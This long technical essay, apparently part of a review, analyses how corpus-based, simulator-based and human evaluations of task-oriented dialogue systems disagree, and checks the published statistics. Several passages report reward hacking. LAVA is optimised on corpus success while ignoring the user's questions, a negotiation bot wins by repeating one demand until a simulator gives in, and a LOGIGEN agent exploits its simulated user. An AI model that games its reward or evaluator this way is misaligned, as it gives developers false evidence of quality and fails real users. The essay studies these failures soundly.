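LaRL led DAMD by 19 points on stored conversations, but this lead disappeared in live ones. The corpus tests were unequal, because LaRL received the correct dialogue state from the annotations while DAMD had to predict its own. *SOLOIST* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists a score of 77.9% for DAMD with the correct state, 1.3 points behind LaRL. This weakens the case for explaining the lost lead by Goodhart's law, even though LaRL's developers had trained it on corpus success.

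Under equal conditions, the two systems were about level offline, as they were with simulated users and with people. Nearly all of LaRL's apparent lead came from the test set-up, so training on the metric can explain very little of it. The training could still have done harm, but Takanobu and colleagues tested only the finished system, so it can't be compared with an earlier version.

### How far 100 workers per system can support a ranking

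The full results for the five systems that people tested are below, with the study's own numbering.

| System | Components | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT, rules, stored sentences | 80.9% | 62% |
| 16 | DAMD | 48.5% | 23% |
| 11 | BERT, rule-based tracker, LaRL | 47.7% | 23% |
| 13 | SUMBT, LaRL | 40.4% | 14% |
| 6 | SUMBT, rule-based policy, stored sentences | 27.8% | 27% |

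System 6 came last of the five in simulation but second with people. However, its lead over systems 11 and 16 with people is only four points, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so the true order could easily be the opposite. The four systems below system 1 range from 14% to 27%, and four equally good systems would differ at least that much by chance about one time in seven. Only system 1 has a clear lead, at 35 points over system 6 with a margin of error of 13 points.

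The simulator exaggerated the advantage of systems 11 and 16 over system 6, whatever the correct order is. Those two led by about 20 points in simulation, but by at most eight with people, allowing for the margin of error. Takanobu and colleagues attribute the general drop in success to people's more varied language, since the simulator and the systems both learned from MultiWOZ. They do not explain why system 6 did equally well with simulated and human users.

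Systems 6 and 13, which share a tracker, are the best candidates for a real rank reversal. The version with LaRL was 12.6 points ahead in simulation and 13 points behind with people. A given pair of equal systems would show a gap that large about 2% of the time, but this pair is the most extreme of several possible pairs, so the evidence is only suggestive.

That 14% is also an unfair measure of LaRL. In the 2019 competition that Kim and colleagues describe, which used the same platform, one team also combined SUMBT with LaRL. *Results of the Multi-Domain Task-Completion Dialog Challenge* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2020) reports that crowd workers judged 54.9% of this team's conversations successful, about the same as the 56.5% for a baseline built mostly from rules. Performance evidently depends a great deal on how a team connects and adjusts the models.

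Takanobu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that simulated evaluation correlates moderately well with human evaluation. Their Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, range from 0.46 to 0.72. But each system has its own coefficient, so these numbers can't measure whether the simulator and people rank the systems alike. System 6 has the highest coefficient, although its rank changed the most. The coefficients most likely measure whether the goals that a system completed with the simulator were also the ones it completed with people. That helps a developer find the tasks a system has trouble with, but not choose between two systems.

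Across the five systems in the table, the correlation between the two success rates is 0.84. Almost all of this agreement comes from system 1, which was far better than the rest in both tests. Without that system, the correlation is −0.30.

Competitions provide larger samples of systems. Across the 11 teams ranked in 2019, simulated and human success had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.74, calculated from figures published by Li and colleagues. The system that did best with people was built on GPT-2, a pretrained language model, and came fifth in simulation. The leader in simulation relied mostly on rules and came second with people. *Multi-Domain Task Completion Dialog Challenge II at DSTC9* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a follow-up with up to 500 human conversations per team, and its figures give a correlation of 0.79 across ten teams. This kind of simulator can separate strong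 systems from weak ones but is unreliable for choosing among the strong ones.

The follow-up also revealed a weakness in the human judgements. Workers could not see the database, so they could not tell a correct phone number from a wrong one. When the organisers checked the details that workers had received, one team's success rate fell from 82.6%, the highest of all, to 62%, below two other teams. Workers in Takanobu and colleagues' study also judged success themselves, so that study's 62% for system 1 may be too high.

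### SOLOIST and a case where the rankings agreed

Offline and live evaluations sometimes rank systems in the same order. Peng and colleagues built SOLOIST by training GPT-2 on about 36,000 task-oriented dialogues from other datasets, then training it to imitate the dialogues in MultiWOZ. They compared it with the winner of the 2019 competition, which also uses GPT-2 but without the intermediate training on other datasets.

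| System | Corpus success | People |
|---|---|---|
| SOLOIST | 72.9% | 91.67% |
| 2019 winner | 62.4% | 68.32% |

SOLOIST led by 10.5 points on stored conversations and by 23 points in conversations with people. Peng and colleagues think the lead was larger with people because the crowd workers used more diverse language, which SOLOIST handled better because of its broader training.

The conditions for agreement were good. Both systems learned from examples, and neither team trained its system on the success score. Both systems also had to predict their own dialogue state in the corpus test, so the offline result reflected how well they understood the user. Their designs are also very similar, so any distortion from the fixed user turns probably affected them about equally.

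The comparison is still weak evidence that corpus success is a good guide, because two unrelated rankings of two systems would agree half the time by chance. Peng and colleagues collected 120 conversations with SOLOIST but took the winner's result from the competition, so different workers tested the two systems at different times. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a 23-point gap in samples of this size, but the difference in workers could have contributed to it. The 91.67% success rate is also based on the workers' own judgements, and in the follow-up competition, checking such judgements against the database lowered success rates by 9 to 27 points.

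Gao and colleagues also call SOLOIST's corpus and human results consistent. They report four systems offline and five with people, but SOLOIST is the only system in both tables, so the results agree only in that SOLOIST came first in each.

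## The system with the best corpus score loses in live conversation

Corpus and live rankings agreed for SOLOIST, which was never trained on the success score. They disagreed for LAVA, which was trained on corpus success until it outscored the human clerks. Its developers left tests with people for later. Lubis and colleagues, most of whom had worked on LAVA, ran those tests in 2022 with four systems. LAVA had the best corpus score by 20 points, but with people it finished 27.5 points behind the system with the worst corpus score.

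### The four systems

AuGPT (Kulhánek, Hudeček and colleagues, 2021) did best with people. Its developers started from the small version of GPT-2 and trained it on about 35,000 task-oriented dialogues from two other datasets, then on MultiWOZ. They also translated every line into ten languages and back, which gave ten paraphrases of each request. AuGPT learned by imitation, and a secondary task was to detect dialogues in which the developers had swapped in a wrong reply or dialogue state. It predicts its own dialogue state. The developers chose the final version by its success with a simulator, although another version did slightly better on the corpus (69.1% against 67.3%).

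LAVA took part in the version that had reached 94.8% on the revised scoring script, with corpus success as its only reward.

Lubis and colleagues built the variant LAVA+PLAS for the study. It also picks a code and turns it into words, but its reward comes from a critic, a network that estimates how well a dialogue will end. PLAS stands for "policy in the latent action space", a training method that other researchers had used on robots.

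HDSA, described in *Semantically Conditioned Dialog Response Generation via Hierarchical Disentangled Self-Attention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019), learned by imitation alone. It produces a reply in two steps. A predictor decides what the reply should do, such as recommending a hotel by name, and a generator writes the sentence. The 625 possible decisions are combinations of 44 units for domains, actions and details, and each unit switches on its own part of the generator.

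On stored dialogues, LAVA, LAVA+PLAS and HDSA received the correct dialogue state from the annotations. For live conversations, Lubis and colleagues gave all three the same state tracker, which got the full state right in about 52% of turns on the MultiWOZ test set. Hand-written rules filled in the placeholders. If the rules found nothing to fill in, the user saw "I'm sorry, could you say that again?"

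### Results in three tests

Each system held 1,000 conversations with an agenda-based simulator and 400 with paid workers. The table shows success rates with 95% margins of error, along with the workers' average rating out of 5.

| System | Corpus success | Simulated users | People | Rating by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA | 94.8% ± 1.5 | 40.0% ± 3.0 | 63.25% ± 4.7 | 3.44 |
| HDSA | 74.5% ± 2.7 | 25.9% ± 2.7 | 55.25% ± 4.9 | 3.09 |
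| LAVA+PLAS | 73.4% ± 2.7 | 45.3% ± 3.1 | 63.0% ± 4.8 | 3.34 |
| AuGPT | 67.2% ± 2.9 | 83.3% ± 2.3 | 90.75% ± 2.9 | 4.34 |

The reversal between LAVA and AuGPT is far too large to be noise. LAVA led by 27.6 points on the corpus but trailed by 27.5 in conversations with people, where the margin of error on the difference is about 5.5 points. AuGPT also scored far higher with the simulator, and needed an average of 14.5 turns per conversation, compared with 26.6 for LAVA.

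A large reversal can also occur without training on the metric. Unlike LAVA, HDSA was not trained on corpus success, but it too beat AuGPT on the corpus, by 7 points, and then lost to it by 35 points in conversations with people.

The dialogue state may explain part of the change in ranking. AuGPT predicted the state itself in every test, while its three rivals were given the correct state offline and an unreliable one live. The correct state accounted for nearly all of LaRL's corpus lead over DAMD, and it may have raised the rivals' corpus scores here too. In results that *LAVA* lists, SOLOIST scored 6.4 points higher with the correct state, though SimpleTOD scored 3 points lower. SOLOIST is closer to AuGPT in design. If AuGPT gained as much as SOLOIST did, HDSA's corpus lead would almost disappear, but LAVA would still be about 21 points ahead.

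AuGPT's other advantage is its training data. Lubis and colleagues attribute its better understanding and wording to its large pretrained model and additional dialogue datasets. As with SOLOIST, broader training probably helped more in conversations with paid workers than on stored dialogues, whose wording resembles the MultiWOZ training data.

The workers' ratings probably overstate AuGPT's success as well. A version of AuGPT was the competition entry that lost about 20 points when the organisers checked its answers against the database. In a separate analysis by Kulhánek and colleagues, expert annotators held 130 conversations with the final system and found errors in 50 of them, most commonly made-up information, although 86.9% of the conversations succeeded. But a 20-point drop would still leave AuGPT at about 70%, ahead of LAVA's unchecked 63%, so their order would most likely not change.

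HDSA's live results are harder to interpret. When the simulated user asked for a booking, HDSA booked the right place only 6.7% of the time, yet 55% of the paid workers said they had reached their goal. Either the workers were lenient or the simulator often failed to recognise HDSA's bookings.

Simulated success rates also depend on the software. Kulhánek and colleagues measured 60.1% for AuGPT on the same platform, 23 points lower than in the later study, although the share of completed dialogues and their average length were nearly identical. The platform's definition of success probably changed between versions. This doesn't affect comparisons within the table, because Lubis and colleagues ran all four systems on one version.

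### An unanswered question about star ratings

A dialogue in the study's appendix shows how LAVA scores well on corpus success without answering the user. The user wants a place to stay in a certain area and price range. The human clerk had replied that there were several guesthouses and offered to book one. LAVA instead gives a hotel's address, postcode and phone number.

The stored user then asks whether it has a particular star rating. LAVA answers with a guesthouse's name, area, phone number and postcode, but does not mention stars. The user asks for something in a particular price range, and LAVA gives the address, postcode and phone number again. When the user asks for "a nice one" and gives the number of people and nights, LAVA says it has booked a room and gives a reference number. The next stored line, "that sounds perfect", was the user's reply to a different offer that the clerk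 had described.

The dialogue counts as successful because LAVA has named places and produced every detail the goal requires. A live user who asked about stars would have had to repeat the question, which is consistent with LAVA's long conversations in simulation.

### Scoring each reply in its real context

Lubis and colleagues propose replacing corpus success with a critic trained on the same stored dialogues. They describe this as the first use of offline reinforcement learning (training only on recorded data) to evaluate dialogue systems, though *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, by Jiang, Dai and colleagues, had proposed a related method.

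The critic estimates the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the expected total reward if the system gives reply a in situation s and then continues as usual. The situation consists of what the user has said so far and the dialogue state. The critic also receives the user's goal, which the system never sees. This is legitimate because the critic only has to evaluate conversations.

The reward is 0 at every turn until the last, when it is 1 if the dialogue succeeded and 0 if it failed. The critic must therefore learn what an early reply is worth from what comes later. It does so with the Bellman update, which repeatedly moves each estimate towards this target:

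Q(sₜ, aₜ) → E[ rₜ + γ Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ]

The value of a reply is its immediate reward plus the value of the next reply, which is reduced slightly by the discount factor γ because it comes later. E is an average over the situations that might follow. In training, the current reply aₜ comes from the human clerk in the corpus, and the next reply aₜ₊₁ is what the system under test would write in the next stored situation. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target.

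Suppose γ is 0.99 and a stored dialogue with three clerk replies succeeded. The clerk's last reply earns 1. The target for the clerk's second reply depends on what the system would have written at the third turn. If the critic's current estimate for that reply is 0.60, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594. If the system would have replied as well as the clerk, with a value of 1, the target is 0.99. Poor replies late in a dialogue therefore lower the estimates for every earlier turn, including the opening. A system's final score is the average estimate at the opening turn of the test dialogues, multiplied by 100.

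The 0.60 is hard to estimate because the corpus records only what happened after the clerk's replies, and nobody ever gave the system's reply to that user. The critic has to generalise from similar replies by clerks, some of which belong to dialogues that failed. Networks' estimates are often far off for cases unlike their training data, and a system that learns from the critic will come to favour the replies that the critic overestimates most.

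To counter this, Lubis and colleagues make the critic pessimistic. They use dropout, which switches off a random 30% of a layer's units, and run the network K times on the same reply. Each run gives a slightly different estimate, and they keep the lowest:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = min Qₖ(sₜ, aₜ), over the runs k = 1, …, K

Three runs on a familiar kind of reply might give 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59, and the result is the lowest score, 0.59. Three runs on an unfamiliar kind might give 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45, which have the same average, but the result is 0.45.

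The critic avoids context mismatch because it takes every earlier reply from the corpus and only the reply it evaluates from the system. In the hotel dialogue, the question about stars therefore follows the clerk's offer of guesthouses, which prompted it, and the critic evaluates LAVA's answer to that question. For the next turn, the clerk's real answer replaces LAVA's in the history.

The critic gave LAVA's eight replies in that dialogue values of 0.473, 0.457, 0.448, 0.446, 0.421, 0.417, 0.410 and 0.416. Lubis and colleagues cite the decline as a sign that the critic penalises out-of-context replies, but the individual steps don't fit this explanation well. The value falls by 0.016 when LAVA fails to answer the question about stars. It falls most, by 0.025, at the fifth reply, where LAVA gives the reference number the user asked for. The eighth reply, "you are welcome. have a great day!",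 is almost the same as the clerk's farewell and ends a dialogue that seems to have gone well, so its value should be nearly 1.

### LAVA against LAVA+PLAS

The critic also served as the reward for LAVA+PLAS. Training alternated between improving the critic and adjusting the system towards codes to which the critic gave higher scores. A penalty discouraged the system from moving away from the code of the clerk's reply. Averaged over five training runs, this raised corpus success from 52.0% to 67.5% and success with the simulator from 31.9% to 39.4%.

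LAVA and LAVA+PLAS make a cleaner comparison than LAVA and AuGPT because neither has a large pretrained model. Both had the correct dialogue state offline, and with live users both used the same tracker and the same rules for filling in placeholders. LAVA led by 21.4 points on the corpus but by only 0.25 points with live users, where the margin of error was about 6.7 points. The workers' ratings differed by only 0.1, also within the margin of error. The live results are consistent with a small advantage for either system, but not with one anywhere near 21 points.

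The systems still differ in their codes as well as their reward. LAVA's codes are combinations of discrete choices, while LAVA+PLAS uses a list of 200 continuous numbers. In *LAVA*, RL on corpus success added 25 points to the version with discrete codes but only 6 to the same design with continuous codes, although the two had started about level. LAVA's lead over LAVA+PLAS may therefore come from its discrete codes, which let RL raise the score further, as well as from its reward. Either way, optimisation produced the lead, and people did not notice it.

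LAVA+PLAS was also selected partly on corpus success. Within each training run, Lubis and colleagues kept the version with the highest corpus success, and they used the best of the five runs in the live tests without saying how they chose it. That run scored 45.3% with the simulator, about 6 points above the average run and 5 points above LAVA. An average run would have tied with LAVA at about 40%, so LAVA+PLAS's small lead with the simulator, which it did not have with people, may reflect this selection.

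The results do not establish that training on corpus success made LAVA worse for live users, because nobody tested LAVA with live users before RL. The closest available comparison is with LAVA+PLAS before its own RL, which succeeded with 31.9% of simulated users, compared with 40.0% for LAVA after RL. The two systems had different earlier training, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that RL on corpus success helped a little. The corpus score exaggerated the gain, and did so more for LAVA than for a system trained with another reward.

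The critic has the same bias in the other direction. Its scores below include those for the human clerks and for a version of HDSA that was given the clerk's annotated decision about what each reply should do. That version can't hold a live conversation because no such annotations exist for a new user.

| System | Critic's score | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Human clerks | 52.68 | – |
| AuGPT | 52.45 | 90.75% |
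| LAVA+PLAS | 51.76 | 63.0% |
| HDSA with annotated decisions | 49.89 | – |
| HDSA | 49.00 | 55.25% |
| LAVA | 48.95 | 63.25% |

The critic scores LAVA+PLAS just below AuGPT, although people found it 28 points worse. It scores LAVA last, level with HDSA, although people succeeded with LAVA 8 points more often than with HDSA. The critic's scores for LAVA+PLAS and LAVA differ by 2.8 points, which is 80% of the range across the four systems that people tested. On corpus success, the two systems differ by 78% of the range, with LAVA ahead. Each measure strongly favours the system trained on it, but people found no difference between the two systems.

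Lubis and colleagues acknowledge that each system did significantly better on its own reward and that the gap narrowed in live tests. They take this as a reason to define rewards carefully. It is also a reason not to use the critic to compare a system trained with a critic against one trained without. They trained a separate critic to evaluate each system, so LAVA+PLAS was not scored by the network that trained it. But the two critics used the same method and corpus, so they may well share errors.

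### Correlations across four systems

The main evidence for the critic is its correlation with success as judged by people. Lubis and colleagues report correlations of −0.460 for corpus success, 0.755 for the critic and 0.991 for success with the simulator. They conclude that the critic's correlation is strong and that corpus success has a moderate inverse correlation, which they attribute to context mismatch.

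These figures are Pearson correlations over the four systems, as the published success rates confirm, although the paper labels them Fleiss' kappa. Fleiss' kappa measures how consistently several raters sort items into categories, so it does not apply to two lists of percentages. The systems average 77.475% success on the corpus and 68.0625% with people. Each system's distances from these two averages, and the product of those distances, are as follows.

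| System | Corpus, distance from average | People, distance from average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | −10.28 | 22.69 | −233.1 |
| LAVA | 17.33 | −4.81 | −83.4 |
| LAVA+PLAS | −4.08 | −5.06 | 20.6 |
| HDSA | −2.98 | −12.81 | 38.1 |

The products add up to −257.7. The squared distances add up to 431.2 for the corpus and 727.7 for people. The correlation is therefore

r = −257.7 / √(431.2 × 727.7) = −0.460

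The same calculation reproduces the figure for the critic, and the one for the simulator differs only in the third decimal place. For BLEU, the published scores give a correlation of about zero instead of the reported 0.343, a difference too large to come from rounding.

The usual way to obtain a margin of error for a correlation is Fisher's transformation, which converts r into a number z whose error is roughly normal:

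z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = −0.497

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), which is exactly 1 for four systems. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from −0.497 − 1.96 = −2.457 to −0.497 + 1.96 = 1.463, which corresponds to a correlation between −0.99 and 0.90. The formula assumes a random sample from a normally distributed population, which these four systems are not, so the interval is only a rough guide. Even so, the data are compatible with corpus success being a very good predictor, a very bad one or anything in between.

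A correlation across only four systems can establish little, because if two normally distributed measures are unrelated, it is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. A correlation at least as far from zero as −0.46 would then occur 54% of the time, and one at least as far from zero as the critic's 0.755 would occur about a quarter of the time. Only a correlation as strong as the simulator's would be rare, occurring less than 1% of the time.

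Leaving out one system at a time shows what the figures depend on.

| Measure | All four (95% interval) | Without AuGPT | Without LAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus success | −0.46 (−0.99 to 0.90) | 0.48 | −1.00 |
| Critic | 0.76 (−0.75 to 0.99) | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Simulator | 0.99 (0.65 to 1.00) | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Without AuGPT, the correlation for corpus success becomes positive and slightly exceeds the critic's. The critic appears better only because it ranks AuGPT first, while corpus success ranks AuGPT last. AuGPT is also the system that had to predict its own dialogue state in the corpus test.

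Without LAVA, the only system trained with corpus success as its reward, the correlation falls to almost exactly −1. If training on the metric were responsible for the negative correlation, removing LAVA should have raised it. The overall correlation of −0.46 is therefore very weak evidence for Goodhart's law. The evidence for Goodhart's law comes from comparing LAVA with LAVA+PLAS, which differed greatly in corpus score but performed the same with people.

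### How far the critic can be trusted

The critics' margins of error are only 0.02 to 0.09 points, so Lubis and colleagues infer that most of the differences between systems are statistically significant. But these margins appear to cover only the variation between test dialogues. Each system has its own critic, and retraining a network from a different random start usually changes its estimates. Without repeated training runs, we can't tell whether the 0.23-point difference between AuGPT and the human clerks would remain if the critics were retrained.

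The scores also should not be read as success rates. The clerks score 52.68, but their corpus success rate on the same dialogues is 82.3%. Some of this gap is expected because discounting and the pessimistic minimum both lower the estimate. The clerks also rank first partly because of how the score is calculated. The critic was trained on their replies, so the repeated runs should agree most closely on them, and taking the minimum should lower their score least. The minimum would penalise a system for unusual replies even if they were better.

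The critic restores the true history at each turn, so, like a corpus test, it can't show whether a system recovers from its mistakes. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that call software functions during a conversation, also gives models the true history. It warns that models can pick up the style and the correct sequence of calls from earlier turns, which inflates their scores later in the conversation.

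This can change rankings even when no system was trained on the metric. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2021) compared models that answer a series of questions about a text, scoring them on the true history and in conversations with people. GraphFlow beat a BERT-based model on the true history, but the BERT-based model did better with people. Two other models, HAM and ExCorD, scored 65.4 and 67.7 on the true history, a significant gap, but their accuracy with people was almost identical, at 87.8% and 87.9%. The critic removes the incoherence of pseudo-dialogues but has the same limitation.

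Lubis and colleagues describe the critic as independent of both corpus and system. In principle it can be trained on any corpus with dialogue states and a success label, but they tested it only on MultiWOZ. Another learned evaluator did worse on an unfamiliar kind of conversation, which suggests caution. In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs*, Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues (2023) used expert annotators' ratings to train a model at Amazon to recognise poor conversations. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.81 on the kinds of conversation in its training data and 0.60 on questions about shopping, which were new to it. Its task was easier than the critic's, because it was given complete conversations in which real users had reacted to the system.

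The critic has to judge replies that no user ever reacted to. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) treats this as a separate requirement for any learned score. A scorer has to respond correctly to behaviour that is absent from the recorded conversations, and high accuracy on held-out recordings does not show that it can. The only evidence of whether the critic can do this is its ranking of four systems, one of which was trained using the critic.

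No independent replication of that ranking seems to have appeared, and the group behind the critic has since relied on simulated users. In *Infusing Emotions into Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on 15,000 conversations with a simulator and tested it with simulated and human users. They did not use RL to train their system based on a large language model, because simulating that many conversations would have taken more than 20 days on one graphics processor. Avoiding such computation was one of the original arguments for an offline critic. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) did apply RL to a language-model system, again through conversations with a simulator.

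## Systems trained and tested with a simulated user

In the study by Lubis and colleagues, success with a simulator matched success with people much better than the corpus score did. But none of the four systems had learned by talking to the simulator. A system that learns this way may get better at handling the simulator without getting better with people.

### A simulator that tracks the user's goals

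Cheng and colleagues built a user simulator for MultiWOZ from T5, a pretrained language model. It starts each conversation with a list of everything the user wants. On each turn, it reads the list and the conversation so far, chooses the user's next action, such as giving a price range, and writes the user's message. It then removes the items the two sides have dealt with. The conversation ends when the list is empty, either side says goodbye or thank you, or the conversation reaches a turn limit.

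They tested three systems that had learned by imitation.

| System | Corpus success | Success with the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| MTTOD | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| UBAR | 82.8% | 92.0% |
| PPTOD | 79.9% | 86.2% |

MTTOD and UBAR swap places between the corpus and the simulator, but this could easily be noise. With 1,000 dialogues per test, their gap is 2.6 points on the corpus, where the margin of error is about 3 points, and one point with the simulator, where the margin is about 2.5. PPTOD comes last on both tests. Changing the test hardly changed the ranking of these systems, none of which was trained on the success score.

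BLEU needs a reference reply, which a free conversation doesn't have, so Cheng and colleagues added two other scores. The sentence score measures how predictable a reply is to a version of GPT-2 that they fine-tuned on MultiWOZ:

S = −(1/L) Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here L is the number of words or word pieces in the reply and yᵢ is the i-th of them. Lower scores mean more predictable text. The session score is the average confidence, in percent, with which a classifier judges that neighbouring turns belong together, after learning to tell real neighbouring turns from random pairings. Pseudo-dialogues scored about 83 and conversations with the simulator scored 96 to 97, so the simulator removed most of the context mismatch.

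Cheng and colleagues then used RL to train MTTOD and the simulator together. Both programs received a reward of 1 if a conversation met the user's goal and 0 if it did not. Training alternated between 200 conversations that updated one program and 200 that updated the other. Averaged over five runs, success rose from 91.0% to 97.1%, but the sentence score, where lower is better, rose from 0.79 to 0.87, and the session score, where higher is better, fell from 97.1 to 93.8. When a simulated user asked for a restaurant's postcode and phone number, the system's answer began "Cote is cb21uf", which joins the restaurant's name to its postcode. Cheng and colleagues warn that using success as the reward can damage the generated language.

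The two scores are weak evidence of such damage, because wording that is common in the training data scores better. The human dialogues in the test set scored 1.44 and 93.1, worse than the RL-trained system on both. A clerk's perfectly good line about looking out for a blue Tesla scored 1.38, close to the 1.49 for the reply about Cote. RL also does not always cause the damage, since the run with the highest success rate, 98.5%, had a sentence score of 0.79, the same as before RL.

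Adding the session score to the reward did not help. Over five runs, the session score averaged 93.5, slightly lower than when the reward used success alone, and the success rate averaged 88.8%, lower than before RL.

Another, more basic problem with the 97.1% figure is that the system was trained and tested with the same simulator. RL had also changed that simulator by rewarding it for successful dialogues. The 91.0% comes from conversations with the original simulator and the 97.1% from conversations with the changed one, so some of the gain may come from an easier user. Testing the trained system with the original simulator would have separated this effect from any improvement in the system, but Cheng and colleagues report neither this test nor one with people.

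### Repeating a demand until the simulator gives in

A system can also learn to exploit a simulator that stays the same throughout training. Besides their MultiWOZ experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained systems on DealOrNoDeal, a dataset of 5,805 negotiations in which two people divide up a few books, hats and balls. The items are worth different amounts to each person, and neither knows the other's values. A system's reward was the value of the items it got, up to 10 points, or zero if the two sides didn't agree. The simulated partner was a network trained to imitate human negotiators.

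| System | Average reward | Negotiations ending in a deal | Distinct replies | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, imitation only | 3.75 | 59% | 109 | 5.23 |
| Word-level, after RL | 7.61 | 86% | 5 | 8.23 |
| Latent-action, imitation only | 2.65 | 41% | 58 | 5.35 |
| Latent-action, after RL | 7.27 | 87% | 202 | 6.14 |

The word-level system earned the highest reward while using only five distinct utterances across all the test scenarios. In one scenario, the two sides had to divide four books, a hat and a ball. The hat was worth 7 points to the system and 6 to its partner. The system said "I need the hat and ball" three times. The partner rejected the first demand, insisted on the hat after the second, and agreed to the third. The system scored its maximum of 10 points and the partner scored 4.

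Zhao and colleagues call this a loophole in the simulator. It probably exists because human negotiators rarely repeat a sentence word for word, so the simulator had few examples of how people respond to such repetition. This is extremal Goodhart again, because RL pushed the system outside the range of normal negotiation.

The latent-action system used more distinct replies after RL than before, and Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that it had discovered real strategies. In both of their sample conversations, however, the partner objects to the system's opening demand, then agrees when the system repeats it in different words, which gives the system the full 10 points. The simulator may therefore give in to repeated demands regardless of how they are worded. Neither system negotiated with people, so it is unclear whether either could win against them.

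Language-model simulators have similar weaknesses. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which generates practice tasks for customer-service agents, describes "user simulator hacking". When the simulator ran at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words nearly every time, the agent's training reward rose while its performance fell on τ²-Bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. A more varied simulator reduced the problem. The exploitation occurred even though the reward was based on an objective check of whether the agent left a database in the correct final state. In the paper's main benchmark results, DeepSeek-V3.2 also simulated the customer, as it had in training, whereas several competing agents faced GPT-4.1.

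Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, attribute much of this exploitation to sycophancy. A language model that has only a prompt telling it to play a user tends to accept wrong answers or give away the right one, so the system earns rewards without solving the task. They also derive an upper limit on the difference between a system's results with real and simulated users:

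|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max Σᵢ (H − i) δᵢ

J is the expected total reward, R_max is the largest possible reward for one turn, H is the number of turns, and i is the turn index, starting from 0. The simulator's error at turn i, δᵢ, is how far its probabilities for the user's next reply differ from a real user's. Early errors have more weight because they affect every later turn. If the error is δ at every turn, the sum is δH(H + 1)/2, which is 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten.

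This quadratic growth applies when the system can earn a reward at every turn. If the reward comes only at the end, as in Wang and colleagues' own training method, the same reasoning gives a limit of R_max Σ δᵢ, which grows only linearly with the number of turns.

The errors δᵢ also depend on the system, because they are averages over the situations it gets into with real users. A simulator that is accurate for the systems its developers tested it on can be inaccurate for one that demands the hat and ball three times. RL makes this more likely, since it rewards the system for finding situations where it gets more reward with the simulator than it would with real users. Wang and colleagues address this by fine-tuning the simulator on what real users wrote, and they report that this improved the resulting systems.

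### An image-guessing game with human partners

If a system has adapted to a simulated partner, some of its improvement should disappear when a person replaces that partner. Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues tested this with a game called GuessWhich in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (2017). One player sees a secret image and answers questions about it. The other sees only a one-sentence description and has to find the image in a pool of similar ones.

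Other researchers had already built a questioning bot and an answering bot for this task. The bots first learned to imitate human dialogues, then improved through reinforcement learning (RL) by playing with each other. In a pool of about 10,000 images, the questioning bot ranked the secret image around 1,000th before RL and around 500th after.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced the questioning bot with paid workers, who asked nine questions and then clicked on images until they found the right one. Two versions of the answering bot, ALICE, each played 280 games, ten with each of 28 workers. The workers needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the version trained only by imitation and 7.19 with the RL version, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The workers also rated the two versions about equally for accuracy, fluency and four other qualities.

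Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that improvement in games between bots does not seem to predict improvement in games with people. However, they also tested the bots with each other on the smaller pools used in the human games, and those results weaken the conclusion. The table shows the average number of guesses, so lower is better.

| Questioner | ALICE, imitation only | ALICE, after RL |
|---|---|---|
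| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Bot, imitation only | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Bot, after RL | 4.7 | 4.7 |

RL on the questioning bot saved 0.6 to 0.9 guesses, but RL on ALICE saved 0.3 at most. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore in the questioner, which the workers replaced, so they had little to gain from ALICE's training. The margin of error on the human comparison is about 0.8 guesses, so the result is compatible with people gaining the same 0.3.

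The experiment does make it unlikely that the trained ALICE helped people by as much as 0.9 guesses, the improvement RL had given the two bots together. It doesn't show whether the better questioner would be better with people. Testing that would require people to answer its questions, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest as a next step.

### Testing on a second simulator

Researchers sometimes train a system with one simulator and test it with another. A large drop in success suggests that the system has learned something that works only with the training simulator.

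Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, compared two simulated users for restaurant search. One was the rule-based agenda simulator, and the other was a neural network trained on 1,609 dialogues between real users and a spoken dialogue system. They trained five policies with each simulator for 4,000 conversations, then tested every policy on both simulators for 1,000 conversations. The table gives average success rates.

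| Policies trained with | Tested with agenda simulator | Tested with neural simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda simulator | 99.5% | 45.5% |
| Neural simulator | 94.0% | 96.6% |

Policies trained with the agenda simulator were almost perfect with that simulator but failed more than half the time with the neural one. Policies trained with the neural simulator did well with both, although longer training made them more specialised. Between 1,000 and 4,000 training conversations, their success rate rose from 95.4% to 96.6% with the neural simulator but fell from 97.3% to 94.0% with the agenda simulator, a decline that a developer testing only with the neural simulator would have missed.

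To test with people, Kreyssig and colleagues picked from each group the policy that had done best with the agenda simulator and the one that had done best with the neural simulator. Paid workers held 250 conversations with each policy and judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

| Trained with | Chosen for its result with | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Neural simulator | Agenda simulator | 93.4% |
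| Neural simulator | Neural simulator | 91.8% |
| Agenda simulator | Neural simulator | 90.0% |
| Agenda simulator | Agenda simulator | 88.5% |

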